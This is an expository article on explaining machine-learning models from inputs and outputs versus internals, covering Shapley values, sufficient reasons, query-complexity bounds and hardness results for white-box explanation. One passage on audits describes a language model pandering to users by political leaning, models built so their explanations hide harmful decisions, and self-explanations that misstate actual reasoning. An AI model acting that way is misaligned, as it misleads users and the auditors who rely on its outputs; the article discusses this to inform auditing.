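# Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone: computational cost, reliance on heuristics, and comparison with access to internals

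## What each kind of access allows, and what counts as an explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a text, an image or a loan application, into an output, such as a label, a score or another text. Most current models do this using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell why a particular loan application was refused just by reading those numbers. Explanation methods try to answer such questions. A person using a black-box method changes the input, runs the model again, checks whether the output changed, and infers which parts of the input mattered. White-box methods also use the numbers inside the model.

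The person who needs an explanation often can't choose which kind of access to use, because companies that sell access to a model tend to keep its internals private. Even so, people in the European Union may have a right to an explanation when an automated decision harms them, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. So it matters how useful an explanation from inputs and outputs alone is, and how much computation a good one takes.

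### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues take three terms from software testing. *Black-box access* lets a person send the system any input and read the output, but do nothing else. Each such run is a *query*. *White-box access* also lets the person read and change everything inside the model. *Grey-box access* lies in between, giving the person limited internal information in addition to inputs and outputs.

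Probabilities are the usual example of that information, and the one that *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some services return these probabilities along with the text, which reduces the number of queries needed. If a model outputs "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time, someone who sees only the text has to send the question many times to estimate that figure, while someone who sees the probability of "yes" can read it from a single run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this reduction among the benefits of grey-box access for outside evaluators.

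A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. A *forward pass* is one run of the arithmetic from input to output, and an *activation* is any intermediate number the run produces, so activations vary with the input. A *backward pass* goes through the same steps in reverse, starting from one chosen output number, and computes the rate at which that output would change if each activation or input value changed slightly. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. If the rate for some input value is 3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. In a black-box query, the model runs a forward pass, but the person sees only the input and output. A backward pass needs the weights and activations, so it requires white-box access and can't be run on a model that only takes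 in and returns text.

Papers define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and company documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and tool records that a firm holds when it deploys another company's model but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class that firm's access to the model as black-box. To judge an explanation, it is therefore better to find out exactly which numbers its author could read than to rely on the label.

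Each level of access includes the ones below it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that a person with the weights can always compute the output probabilities, and a person with the probabilities can do whatever a person with plain outputs can. White-box access therefore adds options without ruling out any black-box method. Anyone with enough hardware has those options for models whose weights are public, but few outsiders have them for the leading commercial models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access is often limited to a black-box interface and depends on the developer's discretion, though government institutes in the US and UK and a few non-profit evaluators have had more. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface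 but cannot copy the weights.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier takes a text of three sentences and outputs 1 if sentence 1 or sentence 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. Sentence 1 might be "I want a refund", sentence 2 "Please send my money back", and sentence 3 "I bought it in March". Write $x_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and $x_i = 0$ if somebody has removed it. Then

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

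The product term keeps the output at 1, rather than 2, when both requests are present. Sentence 3 is not in the formula, so it does not affect the output. The text contains all three sentences, the output is 1, and somebody wants to know why.

The sentences here are the *units*, the parts of the input that a method keeps or removes as a whole. Units can also be words or regions of an image.

An **attribution** gives each unit a number for its contribution to the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, most of them attributions, all simulate the removal of parts of the input and record what happens to the output. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which quantity they record, and how they summarize the results.

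The simplest way to boil them down is the *leave-one-out* score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the units in $S$ are present. The score of unit $i$ is

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

the drop in output when that unit alone goes. Remove sentence 1, and sentence 2 still holds the output at 1, so sentence 1 scores 0. Sentence 2 scores 0 for the same reason, and sentence 3 scores 0 because it never does anything. The scores are 0, 0, 0. Someone who took them for measures of importance would conclude that nothing in the text mattered, when in fact deleting both requests turns the output to 0.

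Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with hiding one input at a time through the example of a person who has to give the value of "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so both seem irrelevant. They call this approach "myopic" and instead consider every subset of the inputs, then divide the result among them using the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory.

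To get the Shapley value, start from an empty text and add the sentences one at a time. Each time, credit the new sentence with the change in output that it causes. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Three sentences have six orders. In each of them, whichever of sentences 1 and 2 comes first moves the output from 0 to 1 and takes the whole credit, and each comes first in three orders out of six. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2, 0. Many orders share the same intermediate sets, so one can write the average as a sum over subsets:

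$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. For sentence 1 the sum has four terms:

| Sentences already present | Share of orders | Change when sentence 1 joins | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
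| 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

This rule is the only one with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the full output and the output for an empty input. Two units get the same value if they make the same difference whichever other units are present. A unit that never makes a difference gets 0. If two games are added together, so are their values. Leave-one-out scores have all of these properties except the first. In the example, they add up to 0, although the output to be explained is 1.

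Leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure different things. The zeros from leave-one-out are correct because removing any one sentence would leave the output unchanged, which someone checking the classifier for robustness may want to know. The Shapley value divides the credit among the sentences. Covert and colleagues also list methods that add each unit, alone, to an empty input, which here would give 1, 1, 0. All of these scores are correct for the same classifier, and someone who gets them without the formula cannot tell what they measure.

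Computing $v(S)$ also requires deciding what an absent unit is, because machine-learning models "are not coalitional games by default" (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022). Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own figures for "1 OR 1" are 1/8 and 1/8, because they average over everything an unknown value could be instead of deleting it. With both values unknown, the result is 1 in three cases out of four, which leaves only 1/4 to share.

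**Sufficient reason.** A sufficient reason is a set of units that fixes the output whatever the other units are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition for a set $S$ and an input $x$ as

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z,$$

where the units in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $z$. In the example, sentence 1 alone is a sufficient reason, and so is sentence 2 alone. Sentences 1 and 3 together also meet the condition, but with a useless passenger, so people normally ask for a *minimal* reason. That word has two senses. A reason is subset-minimal if nothing in it can go, and cardinally minimal if no other reason has fewer units. For a classifier that outputs 1 when it gets either sentence 1 or both of sentences 2 and 3, the pair {2, 3} is subset-minimal, but {1} is smaller.

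Requiring the output to stay the same for every possible $z$ is strict, and on realistic models it can produce reasons so large that they explain very little. Bassan and colleagues therefore also consider a probabilistic version, in which the output must stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other units are drawn from a chosen distribution.

A **counterfactual** is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, that gives a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal one as the closest possible world in which the score is different, and adds that several different counterfactuals will often inform people better than the closest one alone. If distance is the number of changed units, the running example has exactly one closest counterfactual, which removes sentences 1 and 2 and keeps sentence 3.

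Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals constrain each other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a known duality: the minimal sets of units whose change can flip the output are exactly the minimal sets that share a unit with every minimal sufficient reason, and vice versa. The example above fits this, since the only minimal set that meets both {1} and {2} is {1, 2}. In the paper's own example, the model outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ is 1, and the input (1, 0, 0) gives 0. The only minimal reason is $x_2 = 0$ together with $x_3 = 0$, and changing either value alone is a counterfactual. Redundancy in the input therefore gives many reasons and a counterfactual that must change several units, while an output that depends on several conditions at once has a long reason and counterfactuals that change few units.

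Some researchers think that attributions are the wrong thing to compute. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values in explanation fundamentally flawed, because they can be 0 for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one, where a relevant feature is one that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Covert and colleagues, however, consider the Shapley value the most complete of the removal-based summaries. In the running example, the Shapley value passes the relevance test and leave-one-out fails it. Counterexamples elsewhere show that a Shapley value of 0 does not guarantee that a feature is irrelevant in this sense. Whether they show more than that depends on whether the explanation was meant to identify relevant features.

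### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none.

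Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of collecting counterexamples.

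"What the model actually computes" can mean either the function from inputs to outputs or the steps that produce an output, and the difference matters a great deal for black-box methods. One program could compute $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Another could check for sentence 1, output 1 and stop if it is there, and check for sentence 2 only if it is not. The programs agree on all eight possible inputs, so no number of queries can distinguish them. But on the full text, the second program stops before checking sentence 2. A Shapley value of 1/2 for sentence 2 therefore misdescribes that run, even though it is correct for the function.

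Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They leave the merits of this assumption for later discussion. If it is true, a model's predictions determine its reasoning process, and the only reason to want access to internals is that it might take less computation. But someone who thinks that two models can make the same predictions through different reasoning wants to know which reasoning a model uses, and no amount of computation can establish that from inputs and outputs alone.

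### The dispute over black-box explanations

Casper and colleagues mostly make the practical case. There are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system completely by trying them, so evaluators rely on heuristics to choose inputs that seem relevant, and any bias in those choices carries over to their conclusions. They call black-box explanation methods "often unreliable". They cite work in which counterfactual methods failed to identify the input features that caused an output, and work in which an adversary built a system so that black-box explanations of its harmful decisions looked innocent. They add that when language models explain their own decisions, the explanations tend not to match the actual reasoning. These results show that the methods can mislead, but not how often. The paper surveys other people's experiments and does not compare black-box and white-box explanations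 of the same decisions. Charnock and colleagues repeat the point about the input space in 2026, but Casper also co-wrote that paper.

Casper and colleagues' best illustration concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor worries that a model treats conservative and liberal users differently. With queries alone, the auditor can look for pandering in a set of examples, but finding none doesn't rule it out in examples they haven't tried. With access to activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier could do this, the model would lack the information it needs to pander, which is stronger evidence than a set of examples without pandering. But the auditor will have tried only a few of the many possible classifiers, so they can't be sure that none would work, and Casper and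 colleagues themselves call such techniques imperfect.

Cen and Alur cite this paper but differ in emphasis. They write that no form of access is "uniformly better than its alternatives" and that the right one depends on the context. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to weights to also being able to inspect every component. An advantage of black-box access is that it provides evidence of how the system behaves. Training data, training code and the bare architecture are all compatible with many different finished models, so what an auditor finds in them may not be true of the model in use. As a case that suits black-box access, Cen and Alur give New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates from outputs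 alone, given a suitable set of applicants.

Much of this argument, though, concerns access to data and training procedures and does not apply to access to weights. Somebody who holds the weights can also run the crash test. On Cen and Alur's list, the advantages of black-box over white-box access are that it protects trade secrets, takes fewer resources, and allows one standard procedure for models of every design. They are also writing about audits, which usually check whether a system meets some requirement, and they agree with Casper and colleagues that white-box and grey-box approaches can be more informative about what to correct. They suggest that a more local, counterfactual approach may suit an individual decision better than a statistical test.

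*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* gives another reason for caution, because generative models are so complicated that someone who has the internal information may still be unable to use it. Extending the running example supports the premise that the input space is vast. The example has eight possible inputs, which a person can try in a minute, but each added sentence doubles the number, and thirty sentences give more than a billion.

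## Working out how many queries an explanation needs

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a text of 50 units, and somebody suggests that five of the units are a sufficient reason. One query can refute this if it keeps the five units, removes some of the others and gets a 0. Each of the other 45 units can be present or absent, which gives $2^{45}$ inputs, about 35 trillion. Proving the suggestion requires testing all of them, because a model known only from its inputs and outputs might output 0 on just one. At a thousand queries a second, this would take more than 1,100 years.

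Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that without assumptions about the model, even checking an exact sufficient reason can take exponentially many queries. So people either assume something about the model or settle for a reason that holds most of the time. Theorists have worked out how many queries this saves.

### Monotone models

A model is *monotone* if adding a unit never changes its output from 1 to 0. The refund classifier is monotone because it outputs 1 whenever sentence 1 or sentence 2 is present. With a monotone model, one query that keeps the five units and removes the other 45 is enough to check the five. If the output is still 1, adding back any of the 45 won't change it.

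In 1988 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a search that uses this property to find a sufficient reason among $n$ units with about $n$ queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, restate it for explanations. The search starts with everything in the text and tries to remove one unit at a time. If the output stays at 1, the unit is gone for good. If the output drops to 0, the unit goes back and stays. On the refund text it runs like this:

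| Sentence tried | Sentences in the query | Output | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 | drop sentence 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | keep sentence 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | drop sentence 3 |

The answer is {2}. If the search had tried sentence 2 first, the answer would have been {1}. The search never has to try a unit twice. Removing sentence 2 gave 0 while sentence 3 was still there, so in a monotone model it must also give 0 after sentence 3 is removed. If the search had to retry units, it could take around $n^2$ queries.

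The answer is subset-minimal, but it may not be the smallest. With the earlier classifier that accepts either sentence 1 or the pair {2, 3}, a search that tries removing sentence 1 first will drop it and end with the pair. Angluin's search guarantees only a set of at most $k$ units. Every possible input has a smallest sufficient reason, and $k$ is the size of the largest of these. Here $k$ is 2, because a text with only sentences 2 and 3 needs both. The text being explained may have a reason much smaller than $k$, and a person with only queries usually has to guess $k$.

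Every query in Angluin's search differs by one unit from some earlier query. Blanc and colleagues prove that any search with this restriction needs a number of queries proportional to $n$, even if $k$ is 1. Suppose the output depends on one unit out of 10,000. Each query can remove at most one unit that no earlier query has removed, so the search in effect tries the units one by one, and after 1,000 queries the chance of naming the right one is at most 10 per cent. A search that can remove many units at once can find the right one in 14 queries by removing half of the units, checking whether the output changes, and repeating this on the half that matters.

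Halving works when only one unit matters. For larger $k$, the 2022 paper gives an algorithm that builds up a reason from nothing, using on the order of $k^8 \log n$ queries. If each unit is kept with probability $p$ and removed otherwise, the chance that a monotone model outputs 1 rises with $p$. The *critical probability* is the value of $p$ at which that chance is one half. The algorithm uses random queries to estimate which unit affects the output most at the critical probability, fixes that unit, and starts again with the rest. Each step moves the critical probability by at least an amount on the order of $1/k^3$, so after roughly $k^3$ steps it reaches 0 or 1, and none of the remaining units can change the output. The algorithm repeats this whole process up to about $2k$ times to get a sufficient reason for the text at hand, and Angluin's search then trims the result to $k$ units.

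The newer algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. With 50 units and $k = 5$, $k^8$ alone is 390,625, while Angluin's search takes about 50 queries. Even if the formula's omitted constant were 1, the newer algorithm would need fewer queries only above roughly nine million units.

No algorithm can do better than about $k \log n$ queries, which follows from counting the possible answers. For example, fifty units contain 2,118,760 sets of five. If any one of these might be the only right answer, 21 yes-or-no outputs can't distinguish them all, because they have only 2,097,152 possible patterns, so at least 22 queries are necessary. This limit doesn't apply with grey-box or white-box access, since a probability or a gradient can carry more information than a yes or no.

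Many models aren't monotone. For example, a text might contain the sentences "I want a refund", "Forget the refund" and "Sorry, ignore that last sentence". A sensible classifier outputs 1 for the whole text and 0 for the first two sentences alone. Angluin's search keeps sentence 1, drops sentence 2, then drops sentence 3, and returns {1}. The correct reason is {1, 3}, because adding sentence 2 back to sentence 1 alone changes the output to 0. All the outputs observed during the search are consistent with a monotone model, so the person gets no warning of the error.

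### Arbitrary models

If the model can be anything, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as $2^k$. Blanc and colleagues get this figure from a model that outputs 1 only if $k$ particular units are each in a particular state, some present and some absent. The person querying the model knows neither the units nor the states. The text contains all the units, so the output is almost certainly 0.

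Anyone who knew the combination could explain the 0 at once. If the lock requires unit 7 to be absent and the text contains it, then unit 7 alone guarantees a 0. But someone who doesn't know the combination opens the lock with probability $1/2^k$ per query, and until then every output is 0, which reveals almost nothing about which units matter. For $k = 20$ the probability is one in 1,048,576. So the search can take a very large number of queries even though the explanation is a single unit.

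More exactly, somebody who makes $q$ queries and then names $\ell$ units out of $n$ succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{q}{2^k} + \frac{k\ell}{n}.$$

The second term accounts for lucky guesses. With 100,000 units, $k = \ell = 20$ and 100,000 queries, the total is just under 10 per cent. With 50 units, the second term alone is 8, so the bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The $2^k$ figure therefore applies to inputs with far more units than $k\ell$, such as long documents or finely divided images.

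Grey-box access to output probabilities might make the combination easier to find. If the model's score rises a little for each condition that the input meets, a person can change one unit at a time and find the whole combination in about $n$ queries. If the score stays flat until all the conditions are met, grey-box access doesn't help.

A small $k$, on the other hand, greatly reduces the number of queries needed, even for a model that isn't monotone. In the example of five units out of 50, suppose the person knew that $k$ was at most 5. If the five units were not a sufficient reason, some setting of the other 45 would change the output. That changed output would itself have a sufficient reason of at most five units, and every setting that contained this reason would also change the output. At least 1 in 32 settings would do so, which rules out a lone exception among the 35 trillion. Ninety-five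 random queries that all leave the output unchanged would therefore establish the reason with 95 per cent confidence. For $k = 20$, the same check takes about 3.1 million queries. However, nobody can verify that $k$ is at most 5 with a few queries, because that is a claim about every possible input.

Being able to choose the queries can also reduce how many are needed. Consider a monotone model that outputs 1 only if $k$ particular units are all present. Random inputs contain all $k$ once in $2^k$ tries, so someone who has only a record of random inputs and their outputs needs about $2^k$ of them. Angluin's search would find the $k$ units in about $n$ queries. A log of past decisions is therefore much less useful than black-box access, at least if the logged inputs are as scattered as random ones.

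### Accepting some error

Suppose the person gives up on proof and asks how often the output changes when the five units stay and the others vary at random. This frequency is the *error rate* of the set. To estimate it, make $m$ random queries and count the changes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

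$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 738 queries. The number of units doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 queries are enough for 50 units or 50,000. To get within 0.01 instead of 0.05, the person needs about 18,400 queries.

If none of the 738 queries changes the output, a sharper calculation puts the error rate below about 0.4 per cent with the same confidence. That still allows up to about 140 billion exceptions among the 35 trillion inputs. Whether they matter depends on whether anyone will send the model one of them, either by chance or after deliberately searching for one.

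Tolerating error can also change which explanation a method gives. Take the case of a model that outputs 0 if exactly one of its 50 input units is missing and 1 otherwise. The only exact sufficient reason for the full text is all 50 units, since removing any one of them gives a 0. But only 50 of the $2^{50}$ possible inputs give a 0, so the empty set has an error rate of practically zero, and a method that tolerates error can report that no unit is necessary. Blanc and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between brevity and precision that users should be able to make for themselves. They mention cases in which a single feature has an error rate of 1 per cent while the only exact reason contains every feature.

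Finding a set with a low error rate is harder than checking one. The best-known heuristic is Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the unit that lowers the estimated error rate most. Ribeiro and his co-authors found in experiments and a user study that people understood the resulting explanations well, but proved nothing about how large the sets might get.

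The 2021 paper gives a simple case where Anchors fails. The output is 1 if exactly one of two particular units is present. Together, these two units are a sufficient reason, but either alone leaves the error rate at one half, just as an irrelevant unit does. Anchors therefore can't tell relevant units from irrelevant ones at the first step, and may add all 48 irrelevant units before either relevant one. If it breaks ties at random, it adds 16 irrelevant units on average. A version that keeps several candidate sets at once has similar failures.

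Blanc, Lange and Tan instead choose units by *noise sensitivity*, the probability that the output changes when each unit has a small chance of getting a new random state. If that chance is 0.1, each unit flips with probability 0.05. In the example, the output changes if exactly one of the two relevant units flips, which happens 9.5 per cent of the time. Fixing one of them lowers this to 5 per cent, while fixing an irrelevant unit leaves it at 9.5 per cent, so the first step picks a relevant unit.

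For any model, and for all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, this method provably finds a set whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of units, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the average size of the smallest exact reason. The size of the set depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and that average, but not on the number of units.

The proof relies on a bound on the depth of a decision tree that imitates the model, and that bound contains the factor $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^9$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the factor is $10^{18}$, which is too large for the guarantee about size to be useful for any real text. The method may do much better than the theorem guarantees, as algorithms often do.

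The other problem is that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution. It covers units with two equally likely states and guarantees success on most inputs drawn this way. If the units are the words of a text, most of these inputs are missing about half their words. The text somebody wants explained has every word present, and it could easily be in the fraction $\delta$ of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. The person would probably find out, because the algorithm estimates the error rate of its answer before returning it, and returns nothing if the rate is too high. Blanc and colleagues name the restriction to binary features and uniform inputs as their main limitation.

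### Knowing the whole model

With white-box access, a person could read the lock's combination straight from its program. Does that make sufficient reasons easy to find in general?

A sufficient set stays sufficient when a unit is added. Angluin's method of deleting units therefore works for every model, monotone or not, as long as there is a correct way to check whether the remaining set is sufficient. The search then takes about $n$ checks and returns a subset-minimal reason. Each check takes one query for a monotone model, but it can take up to $2^{45}$ queries to check the five units in an unknown model.

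For some models, access to the internals means the check takes almost no computation. A *perceptron* multiplies each unit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. To check the five units, we set each of the other 45 to whichever state gives the lower sum, which we can tell from the sign of its weight. If the sum still reaches the threshold, no other setting can bring it below, so the five units are sufficient. This single sum replaces 35 trillion queries. We can also easily find the smallest reason by ranking the units by how much they contribute to the output and taking them from the top until the set is sufficient.

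*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard such questions are when the whole model is known. It covers three kinds of model, including decision trees and standard neural networks with binary inputs. A decision tree checks one unit at a time, and each result determines which unit it checks next.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
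| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $m$ units? | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $m$ units flip the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Theorists consider a problem tractable if it has such an algorithm. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have one. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the same for "no". The complete problems are the hardest in their class. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a polynomial algorithm for one would give polynomial algorithms for all of them.

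The check on a neural network is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that a set is insufficient, while there may be no short proof that it is sufficient. Finding the smallest reason puts one search inside another, since we must look for a set and then check that the output stays the same for every setting of the other units. Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$. Most theorists believe they would remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly.

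Neural networks are this hard because they can imitate any logic circuit. A neuron with $n$ binary inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of $-(n-1)$ outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which makes it an AND gate. Other neurons serve as OR and NOT gates. Questions that are hard to answer about circuits are therefore also hard to answer about networks, even for someone who can see all the weights.

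Finding a set that is only roughly the smallest is still hard in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for a neural network, finding a set within a factor of nearly $\sqrt n$ of the smallest is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. With $n = 10{,}000$ units, no fast algorithm can always find a set less than about 100 times the smallest size, unless $\Sigma_2^p$ problems are easier than theorists believe.

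Simple-looking models can also be hard to explain. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares an input with stored examples and copies the label of the closest one, or takes a vote among several. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), finding the smallest sufficient reason on binary inputs is NP-complete with one neighbour and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete with three. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) finds that explaining two linear models that vote together is intractable, although explaining one alone is easy. For an ensemble of a few decision trees, by contrast, several kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time.

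One helpful structure is a sum of separate effects. In a *neural additive model*, a small neural network turns each feature into a number, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of these numbers. If each feature has only a few possible values, one can try them all on its network, note the worst, and then proceed as with a perceptron. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that one can then find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. If features can take any value in a large or continuous range, finding the worst value is a hard problem, and the advantage disappears.

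All these hardness results concern the worst case. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to see analyses of what makes a model hard to explain in practice. Existing software can compute exact reasons for some neural networks and tree ensembles. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues list work that does this with logic solvers, optimization software and tools for verifying neural networks. These tools need the model's definition, so someone who can only query the model can't use them.

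### Missing information and missing computing time

A black-box user and a white-box user can thus both fail to find an explanation, but for different reasons. In the lock example, the black-box user lacks information, because the outputs seen so far are compatible with many combinations and no computer, however fast, could work out the right one from them. The weights completely determine the right combination, but the white-box user may not have enough time to compute it.

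Blanc and colleagues prove the query bounds without assuming anything about what computers can do quickly, whereas NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. If P turned out to equal NP, someone with the weights could answer every question in the table in polynomial time, but a black-box user would still need about $2^k$ queries.

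Some papers make the stronger claim that a problem takes exponential time. Such claims often rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, because they don't follow from P differing from NP. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation had a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Claims that depended on the conjecture have lost that support. The hardness results above don't depend on it, and P versus NP is still open. An algorithm that beats exponential time can still be far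 too slow to use.

### Explaining the model instead of one decision

Everything so far concerns a *local* explanation, one for a single output. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, and one might expect that to be harder. Bassan and colleagues find that it can be easier. Their global reason is a set of features that, on average over inputs from some distribution, fixes the output with probability at least $\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is the required reliability, no longer a chance of failure.)

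The refund classifier shows why averaging helps. Suppose a text contains sentence 2 but not sentence 1, and each sentence is present in a random text with probability 1/2. If nothing is fixed, a random text gets the same output, 1, with probability 3/4. Fixing sentence 1 as absent lowers that probability to 1/2, because only sentence 2 can then produce a 1. Fixing more of the text can therefore make the output less certain. As a result, a search that deletes one unit at a time may get stuck at a set from which no single unit can be removed, even though removing two at once would work.

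Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any model or distribution, fixing another feature never lowers the probability that the output stays the same, averaged over all inputs. Deleting features one at a time therefore always ends in a subset-minimal global reason. In the example, with nothing fixed, two random texts get the same output with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.625$. If they agree on sentence 1, the probability rises to 0.75, because half the time the sentence is present and both outputs are 1, and the other half the outputs match with probability 1/2.

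If the distribution is a dataset, such as 10,000 past loan applications, the whole procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. It only needs to run the model, so it works with black-box access. Under the same conditions, finding a subset-minimal local reason is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. However, the global result shows which features generally determine the bank's decisions, and these may have little to do with why a particular application failed. Its guarantee also covers only the dataset.

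Restricting attention to realistic inputs doesn't always save work, either. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, imagine a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. An algorithm can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason for the tree's output in polynomial time. But that reason has to hold for every way of filling in the remaining pixels, including ways that produce pictures of cats, so it may contain pixels that make no difference for actual digits. Excluding unrealistic images requires a second model to recognize realistic ones, often a large neural network. The explanation then depends on both models, and finding it becomes NP-hard even though the tree is unchanged.

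## Choosing the parts of an input to vary and what replaces them

The number of queries an explanation needs depends on the number of units, and whoever makes the explanation chooses the units. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Angluin's search would need about 150,000 queries to go through them one at a time, but only about 50 if the pixels are first grouped into 50 regions. Grouping the tokens of a 2,000-token text into 50 sentences reduces the number of queries in the same way.

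The next choice is what to put in place of a removed unit. A person can delete a sentence from a text and send the rest, but most image models need a value for every pixel, and a loan model needs one for every field. More queries make the results more precise, but they don't correct a bad choice of units or replacements.

### What grouping hides

Each group gets a single score, which doesn't show how the parts within it contribute. Treating sentences 1 and 2 of the refund text as one unit gives that unit a leave-one-out score of 1, although each sentence scored 0 as a separate unit. Joining sentences 2 and 3 instead gives Shapley values of 1/2 for sentence 1 and 1/2 for the pair, so a reader can't tell from these values that sentence 3 contributed nothing.

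Effects inside a group can also cancel. Suppose one patch of a region raises a score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing the whole region leaves the score unchanged, so the region looks irrelevant. A search that saves queries by starting with large groups and splitting only those whose removal changes the score would never split this region.

Very small units cause a different problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning needs both words. They measure such joint effects separately. For two units the joint effect is

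$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

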